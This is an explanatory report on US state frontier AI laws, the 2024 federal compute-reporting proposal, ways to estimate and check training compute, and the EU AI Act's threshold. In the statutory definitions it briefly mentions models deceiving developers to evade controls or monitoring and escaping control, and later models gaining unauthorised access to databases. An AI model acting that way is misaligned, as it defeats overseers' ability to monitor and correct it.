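# Audits, compute reporting and federal law for frontier AI developers

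## What state laws already require of frontier developers

Frontier AI regulation governs companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the United States, it is so far mostly state law. California enacted the first such statute in September 2025, followed by New York in December and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has passed nothing comparable, although its members have drafted several bills. The three state laws mainly require disclosure. A company must publish how it deals with the gravest risks from its models and tell officials when something goes badly wrong. People who want to add compulsory outside checks, government tests before release or a power to halt a model generally start from these statutes and reuse their definitions.

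### The definitions the three laws share

Developers train a model by feeding it data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any training the developer adds later.

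Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the California bill, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified using this proxy by arguing that progress has come mostly from devoting more resources to training, so the most advanced models generally use the most compute. The staff also acknowledged that as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute.

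A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training a frontier model. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

The statutes define a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits with no meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased decisions and lost jobs. A safety framework, which the statutes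 call a "frontier AI framework", is a company's written procedures for assessing and reducing these risks.

The company must report critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet come to harm, the company would have no duty under these acts to report the theft. California's legislators added the injury requirement late, as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

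Congress could preempt, or override, all three state statutes with federal law, and California's expressly gives way to any federal law that preempts it. President Trump instead threatened, in a December 2025 executive order, to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order led several states, including Colorado and Texas, to roll back or narrow AI legislation, but it did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

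### What companies must publish and report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), became the model for the New York and Illinois laws. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the legislature rewrote in early 2026 through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois's law is Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

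Each of these laws requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company will treat a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its protection of unreleased weights against theft, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models that its own staff use before release. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

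Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model by the day of its release. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the report need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

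Large developers must send officials confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer specifies the alternative schedule, while officials in New York and Illinois have input on it. The California committee's staff considered these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model, when no transparency report yet exists.

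The main differences between the statutes lie in their deadlines, penalties and outside checks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment signed March 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
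| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

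In all three states, a company has only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and it must alert the appropriate police or safety agency. For other incidents, California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. The 72-hour period in New York and Illinois can start earlier in an investigation, once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

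New York and Illinois add a registration duty. A large developer must file a statement naming the company, its principal owners and its contacts, and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The requirement resembles a licence, although neither statute sets out grounds for officials to refuse a filing, and the penalty for ignoring the duty is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees. New York's office also has a general power to write rules, including new reporting requirements, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes in the definitions to the legislature.

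California and Illinois protect whistleblowers who are employed to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for them. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. California's legislators removed contractors from the protection during the final amendments, so it does not cover an outside tester or auditor who discovers a problem.

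Despite these differences, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, judged that the convergence between the first two states mattered more. Much of that convergence came from New York scaling back its law. The amendment cut the fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

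### The audit that California dropped and Illinois adopted

California had considered much stronger measures. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the Attorney General seek court orders and fines of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, or 30% for repeat offences. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He then appointed a working group of academics and policy researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

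SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to carry that out, and an earlier version of the bill included some verification through independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the audits in September 2025 to meet opponents' objections, and in the same round of amendments they lowered the top fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's staff pointed out that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

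Section 10(d) of Illinois's act requires large frontier developers to hire an outside party every year to audit their compliance with "the requirements of this Section". The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Section 10 contains the duties to write, publish and follow a safety framework, to issue transparency reports and to avoid false statements. The audit does not have to cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

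The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, an outside check of whether a developer does what its own framework and the disclosure rules require. An adequacy assessment would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. If a company's framework commits it to testing, before release, whether each model can help with biological weapons, the auditor has to establish whether the tests took place and whether the company published a summary of the results. The auditor does not have to decide whether the tests were any good, or whether the company set its danger threshold in the right place. The auditor must, however, assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over the framework, which goes somewhat beyond checking documents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the duty as one of "safety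 audits of frontier AI models", which makes the audit sound broader than the statute does.

The rules on auditor independence are fairly strict. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier-model safety. It gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and the state does not license auditors for this work.

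Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The act gives those officials no clear right to the full version. The company can be fined for failing to hold the audit or to follow its own framework, but not for a critical report alone. Such a report would, however, help the Attorney General prove that the company had not followed its framework.

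The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the Illinois act as part of a broader shift in regulation from transparency to verification. The act's clause on federal standards supports that reading. All three states let companies satisfy the incident-reporting rules by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if one ever exists. Illinois would also accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

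### What the first year of SB 53 showed

Only California's law has been in force long enough to have a record, and little of that record is public. Starting January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report annually on critical safety incidents, and its Attorney General must report on whistleblower complaints. Both reports will contain only anonymised totals. New York's first incident report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

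The fullest assessment of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. It argues that events since the law passed have strengthened the case for it. Risks that were hypothetical in 2025 are now documented. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, and have gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The paper says policymakers face an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lock in useless rules and waiting may leave people exposed. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can draw on.

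The paper acknowledges that California officials must still decide which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort incoming incident reports. It recommends that the state strengthen the supply of outside evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research itself. These recommendations concern the law's design and don't show whether it has changed how any company behaves. Two of the paper's writers know the law well but helped design the approach they are assessing. Scott Singer, the lead writer, helped write the 2025 California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group behind it and has since moved to Anthropic, a frontier developer.

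### What the laws leave out

The most basic omission is a standard, so companies write their own rules. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 prescribes no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that sets its danger thresholds very high complies as fully as one that sets them low. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, a vague framework is safer for it than an exacting one. It can also relax an inconvenient commitment if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

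Outsiders have few means of checking what companies report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, observes that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The same is largely true of New York, although its office could demand more information through rulemaking. Illinois will have auditors from 2028, but they will check only compliance.

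Officials in all three states also have no power under these acts to stop a model. Developers may publish a transparency report on the day of release, so nobody in government has to see it beforehand, and the release can go ahead even if the report describes an alarming result. The remedy is a lawsuit for money. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the lowest annual revenue at which a company counts as large, and the biggest developers earn far more than that threshold.

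Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law without risking a fine under those clauses. During the debate on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the revenue threshold. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as proof that firms of modest size can build very capable models, and they quoted the governor's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer.

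### Whether disclosure is enough for now

A serious argument for the narrow approach is that nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, so a statute that fixed them in 2025 might already be out of date. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, written from a free-market standpoint, praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment while giving the state timely information about emerging risks. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) likewise presents the law as a blueprint for producing evidence.

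Disclosure also adds little work for companies that already practise it. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors were doing voluntarily. It argued that without a legal duty, companies would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with one another, and that a common rule removes that pressure. This seems right, but it shows only that the law can preserve existing practice, not that existing practice is sufficient.

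Other companies and trade groups thought that even SB 53 required too much. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive, asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, and warned that quarterly risk summaries could attract hackers and foreign adversaries to the state's files. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from the startup advocacy group Engine, adds that rules on the largest models also affect the small firms that build products on them. None of these objections includes a cost estimate. Engine's is hard to assess without one, because requiring a developer to publish a framework places no direct duty on a startup that only uses the developer's model.

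Critics of disclosure reply that evidence from an interested party needs checking before anyone relies on it. If SB 53 is meant to inform later laws, a company that tests its models poorly or describes the results too favorably undermines that purpose, and the state may never find out. Americans for Responsible Innovation also quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". The critics' objection is stronger than the industry's because they accept the law's aim and dispute only whether the law can achieve it. An Illinois-style audit addresses part of this objection, since an auditor who can read the unredacted files should catch a company that skipped its tests, though perhaps not one that ran poor tests exactly as promised.

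OpenAI had opposed earlier state bills but endorsed SB 315, including its audit requirement. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the company regards the emerging state framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, an idea it calls "reverse federalism". When Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had so far been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported.

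The remaining disagreement is largely about timing. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a critical first step. Starting with disclosure and using the resulting evidence to write firmer rules makes sense if the evidence arrives before the dangerous models do. California's first incident totals are currently due in January 2027, and the Illinois audit duty begins a year later.

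## The 2024 US proposal for reporting training compute

The federal government had planned to collect information about frontier models before any state did, and to collect it earlier in a model's life. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Commerce proposed a permanent rule to do this in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order four months later, and the rule never took effect. California, New York and Illinois later wrote the proposed rule's main threshold, 10^26 operations, into their laws.

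### What companies would have had to report

The order applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and could seriously threaten national security or public health. It also applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a set of linked machines powerful enough to train such models. Owners had to disclose each cluster's location and computing power.

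The Commerce Department began with a one-time survey. On January 26, 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent mandatory questions to the companies it believed were developing or planning such models. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would have made this reporting an ongoing requirement.

The proposal would have required a company to email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to start one within six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would have listed everything planned up to October 15. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days, and any follow-up questions within seven days. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop sending notices.

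BIS would have had to ask about four topics: training activities and the protection of the training process from attack; who owned and held the model's weights and how they protected those weights; the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave; and anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security. It could also have asked other questions. The answers would have been confidential, whereas most disclosures under the state laws are public. But BIS would have learned of a model months before training began, rather than by the day of its release.

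The proposal gave BIS no power to delay or stop a training run, so a company that filed on time and answered every question could go ahead even if its answers were alarming.

The proposal covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second and connections between machines of more than 300 gigabits a second. The executive order's interim definition had set the connection speed at more than 100 gigabits a second and had covered only machines in a single data centre. Commerce dropped the single-site condition, so a company could not have avoided reporting by spreading a cluster over neighbouring buildings with fast links. The order had also set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general training threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Commerce left those models to a separate survey.

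### What it would have cost

BIS estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that comes to about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, the whole industry would have spent $1 million a year. The estimate is uncertain because BIS had not yet written the questions, and it leaves out the government's cost of reading the answers. Even if the true cost to the industry were ten times higher, it would be small for companies that can afford a training run of this size.

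The fines were modest too. Under the existing survey regulations, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consequences of failure to comply*, BIS can subpoena a company that ignores a survey and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is a hundredth of California's, but the state laws contain no comparable prison penalty for failing to report.

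### The legal basis and the dispute over it

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president collect information from companies by regulation or subpoena, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony. BIS argued that makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were starting to depend on AI models. It said the government therefore needed to know whether American companies could supply reliable and secure models, and whether adversaries might use such models against the country.

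Critics thought this stretched a defence statute too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, pointed out that the order relied on a Cold War law, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, told BIS that the act was meant for emergencies. Bullock (2024) gave the fullest reply in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, published by the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock acknowledged that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, and that a permanent reporting system was new. But nothing in the section forbids continuous collection, and Congress has widened the act's definition of national defence to include critical infrastructure and homeland security. Presidents of both parties had already used the act for other civilian purposes, such as supplying California with natural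 gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis.

Bullock's argument about the wording of the statute is the stronger one. But no court ever tested it, and the companies most likely to sue showed little interest in doing so. Anthropic asked BIS for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted standardised questions and limits on how the government could use the answers. According to Bullock, none of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting itself.

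### How the proposal ended

Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course, which it did. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Three days later, he ordered officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American AI dominance (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

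The proposal would have added the reporting duty to the federal commerce regulations as section 702.7. Commerce had not adopted it by July 20, 2026, when part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in the government's online edition, eCFR's *Title 15*. Commerce may never have formally withdrawn the proposal either. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, a list of deregulatory actions that federal agencies completed in fiscal year 2025, has no entry for it under Commerce. This is weak evidence, since such a list might omit a proposal that had never been in force.

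The proposal's legal basis allowed Commerce to start collecting information, and a new president to stop the collection, without a vote in Congress.

### How to estimate training compute

A reporting duty that begins before training works only if a company can predict how many operations a run will take. For a language model this is fairly simple. The model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters after each prediction takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

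training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these active parameters count toward training compute. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is 4% below the threshold, and another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it above. A developer could therefore avoid reporting by using slightly less data, probably with little effect on the model.

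Small differences in counting also matter. The proposed rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one would have calculated 4.8 × 10^25 operations for the same model and concluded that it was far below the threshold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × time

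Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a training run might use 40% of their theoretical speed. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, has a combined peak of 10^20 operations a second, which is the proposed reporting threshold for clusters. At 40% of that speed, the cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations, the proposed threshold for training runs, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The smallest cluster that an owner would have to report could therefore complete a reportable training run in about a month.

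The share of peak speed is the least certain number in this calculation. The developer can measure it, but an outsider has to guess. At 30%, the same run would take 39 days, and at 50% it would take 23.

The proposed rule did not prescribe a method for estimating training compute. It also did not expressly list the number of operations among the topics BIS had to ask about, though BIS could have asked for it. It was unclear whether separate stages of training counted as one run, as they do under the state laws.

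### Whether compute tracks danger

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, treats training compute as a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute generally do better on benchmarks. A more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous, but a model that cannot do much is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The problem with a threshold set at a fixed number of operations is that it covers different models every year.

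When Commerce proposed the rule in 2024, it said the threshold exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. Epoch AI projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, and concluded that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. An exact count is hard to get. Epoch AI's data on notable models come from a hand-picked collection, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns is not a census. To find models above 10^25 operations at lesser-known companies, Epoch AI searched public leaderboards for scores as high as those of models known to have used that much compute. This method can miss a large model that nobody has tested in public, and a reporting duty would help fill that gap.

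Chip sales also support the projections. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, chip makers in December 2026 were selling roughly eight times as much computing power per quarter as when Commerce published its proposal. Many more companies can now attempt a training run that only a few could attempt in 2024.

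Growing budgets push more models over the threshold, but better training methods let capable models stay under it, as the California committee's staff acknowledged. Suppose better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, far below the American threshold and barely above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A fixed threshold would eventually cover many ordinary models and miss some dangerous ones. Raising it would cover fewer models, but it would also exempt models as dangerous as those it used to cover.

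Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. In this stage, after the initial training on text, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 1 trillion of them. The learning adds 2.4 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 9.84 × 10^25, still under the threshold. Counting the generation of attempts adds another 8 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26, over the threshold. The proposed rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and expressly included reinforcement learning from human feedback. It did not specify whether generating the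 attempts was part of that process, and a rule written today would need to.

Training compute also excludes the computation used to run the finished model. A user can let a model reason for longer, have it try a problem hundreds of times, or set many copies to work together. Any of these can improve the results without changing the model's training compute. Two companies with identical models could pose quite different risks if only one of them can afford to run ten thousand copies for a month.

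Distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's output, creates a bigger gap. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of a stronger model's output needs 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the threshold. It may not match the stronger model overall, but it can acquire a good part of that model's skill in a chosen field. The proposed rule did not count the larger model's compute towards the smaller one's total. The threshold would still have given officials some warning of what smaller models might soon be able to do if an American company had trained the larger model, because that company would have had to report it.

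A report on a dangerous new cyber capability might give the government only about half a year to prepare before the capability becomes freely available. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. The finding does not show how much of the catching up comes from distillation and how much from larger training runs.

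### Why regulators still use compute, and what else they could use

Developers know roughly how much compute a model will use before they train it, because they have to reserve chips for a large run and plan how many operations it will perform. Other measures require testing the model, which can't happen until it exists. Measuring compute also requires no agreement about which abilities are dangerous. A compute threshold excludes small firms almost automatically, since they seldom have the vast computing power needed to cross it. BIS certified for this reason that its rule would not significantly affect them.

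A compute threshold needs to be more accurate when the consequences of crossing it are more severe. If a harmless model crosses a reporting threshold, its developer loses a few hundred hours. If crossing the threshold led to a ban or a long delay, the same mistake could seriously harm the developer. Failing to cover a dangerous model is serious in either case. Compute therefore makes sense as a first filter for choosing which models officials examine, but much less sense as the sole ground for restricting a model.

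Regulators could instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and computing. This would address several of the problems above, because a company pays for reinforcement learning, failed experiments and running its models as well as for the initial training. It could not avoid the rules by splitting its work into several runs of 9 × 10^25 operations. A spending threshold would also apply to the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. The states' revenue threshold already works partly this way, although revenue is a poor guide to what a young company with rich investors spends on AI.

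A spending threshold also has weaknesses. Companies usually finalise their accounts after the year has ended, when a dangerous training run may be long over. A company can move costs to an affiliate or business partner, or receive computing power in exchange for shares. Chip prices change, so the same sum buys more computation every year. The threshold might cover a large firm that spends billions on advertising algorithms but would miss a small one that distils a dangerous model cheaply. A rule that covered any company exceeding either a compute or a spending threshold would leave fewer gaps than one based on a single measure, but it would still miss the small firm.

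To cover that firm, regulators would have to look at what models can do. A federal order of June 2026 takes this approach. According to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, the government will use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are covered. Such tests track danger more closely than compute does, but they require a model to test, so regulators get no notice before training starts and developers cannot easily tell in advance whether they will be covered.

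### How officials could check a reported figure

The proposed rule allowed for clarifying questions about a company's report but set up no routine checks. If a company reported a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and an official doubted it, outside evidence would have to come mainly from cloud records, chip counts and electricity use.

If the company rented its computers, the cloud provider's bills show how many chips it used and for how long. The 29-day run described earlier would appear as about 69 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could have performed 2.5 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the reported figure implies that the company used 36% of their capacity. That is plausible, but so is the 44% that a true figure of 1.1 × 10^26 would imply. The bills can therefore reveal that a company has understated its compute tenfold, but not whether a company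 close to the reporting threshold is above or below it.

Bills also do not show what the chips were doing. A developer could say it used half of the hours to serve customers or run small experiments, and the provider might be unable to contradict it. Companies that own their data centres have no outside bills, and when a company uses several providers, each has only part of the evidence.

Earlier in 2024, BIS had also proposed that cloud providers whose products assist with AI development verify their customers' identities, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) noted. Executive Order 14110 also required Commerce to propose that American providers report any large training run by a *foreign* customer. Those reports would have revealed some developers abroad, but would not have helped to check an American company that trained its model on an American cloud.

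If a company owns its hardware, officials could check its statements about how many chips it has against the manufacturer's sales records, or visit the data centre and count them. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the time available gives the most compute the company could have used. A reported figure above that maximum must be wrong. If the figure is lower, as it would be for a company hiding a large run, officials would learn only that a larger run was possible. The count also misses chips that the company rents elsewhere or holds through others. The proposed rule covered the foreign branches of American companies but did not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so a company might have argued that it did not apply to those subsidiaries' runs.

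Electricity use is harder to hide. If each chip, together with its share of the servers and cooling, draws an assumed 1.4 kilowatts, then 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts and use about 97 gigawatt-hours in 29 days. The utility's meter would show that, unless the site generates its own power. An official could convert the energy into an approximate number of operations, but would need to know the type of chip, because newer chips perform more operations with the same energy. A data centre also draws power when it serves customers. Their demand tends to rise and fall with the time of day, which might help to separate it from training. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because generating attempts puts much the same load on the chips as answering users does.

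These checks would work best together, and would be most effective against large lies. A company that claimed 10^25 operations after running 100,000 chips at full power for six months would have to explain a large discrepancy. For a figure within about 30% of the threshold, an official would need the developer's own records of the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens, and which jobs ran on which chips. The official could calculate the total from the parameters and tokens and check whether it matched the chip-hours.

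Section 705 of the Defense Production Act covers inspections of this kind and allows officials to question engineers under oath. A company could still keep false logs, but it would have to make them match its bills, its electricity use and the testimony of everyone who worked on the training run.

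## The EU duty to notify regulators of large training runs

The European Union already imposes the kind of duty that the US Commerce Department only proposed. Under the AI Act, which became law in August 2024, a developer must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, about any general-purpose model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore these duties and make them withdraw a model.

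### The notice and how to contest it

The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe such risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to have a significant impact on the EU market. This test is far looser than the American state laws' threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

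The developer then has two weeks to notify, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, starting when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will. Developers will nearly always know before the model meets the condition, because they allocate computing power in advance, according to *Recital 112*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A company that settled on a run of 5 × 10^25 operations at the start of March would have to give notice by the middle of the month, even if training began in June. The American proposal sets fixed quarterly dates, whereas this deadline depends on what a company knew and when, which officials may find hard to prove.

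A developer can contest the classification, but it must show, with its notification, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The guidelines require those arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This is difficult for a company that notifies on time, because it cannot measure the model's capabilities before training. It could at best extrapolate from smaller models or point to an unusual choice of training data.

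### What counts towards the threshold

The preamble to the AI Act counts the computation used in all activities intended to improve a model before deployment, including initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*). The American proposal left unclear whether a developer had to count the computation used to produce training material.

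Counting the compute used to generate training data narrows the gap that distillation leaves. The 30-billion-parameter model described earlier, trained on 10 trillion tokens of a stronger model's output, needs only 1.8 × 10^24 operations for its own training. If the stronger model has 400 billion active parameters, generating those tokens takes another 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24. The total is 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and a slightly longer data set would push it over. The stronger model's own training still does not count. A developer that bought the text from another company would struggle to calculate this total because it would not know how large the other company's model was.

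The rules are lenient for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a new model only in exceptional cases. The July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. A company that adapts a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would take on the provider's duties only if it used more than 10^25 operations itself. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than that, and so does removing a model's safeguards, which can make the model much more dangerous at very little cost.

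Responsibility therefore stays mostly with the original developer, even if it has published its model's weights. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

### Whether an adjustable threshold stays up to date

The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national ministers objects. Defenders of the Act can cite this power in reply to the usual objection that a fixed threshold soon covers the wrong models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. This is quick by legislative standards. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every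 year, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, the longest possible wait.

The procedure for changing the threshold is fast enough, but the Commission has not used it. In July 2026, two years after the Act became law, Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25, although the preamble calls this an initial figure that should change with the technology.

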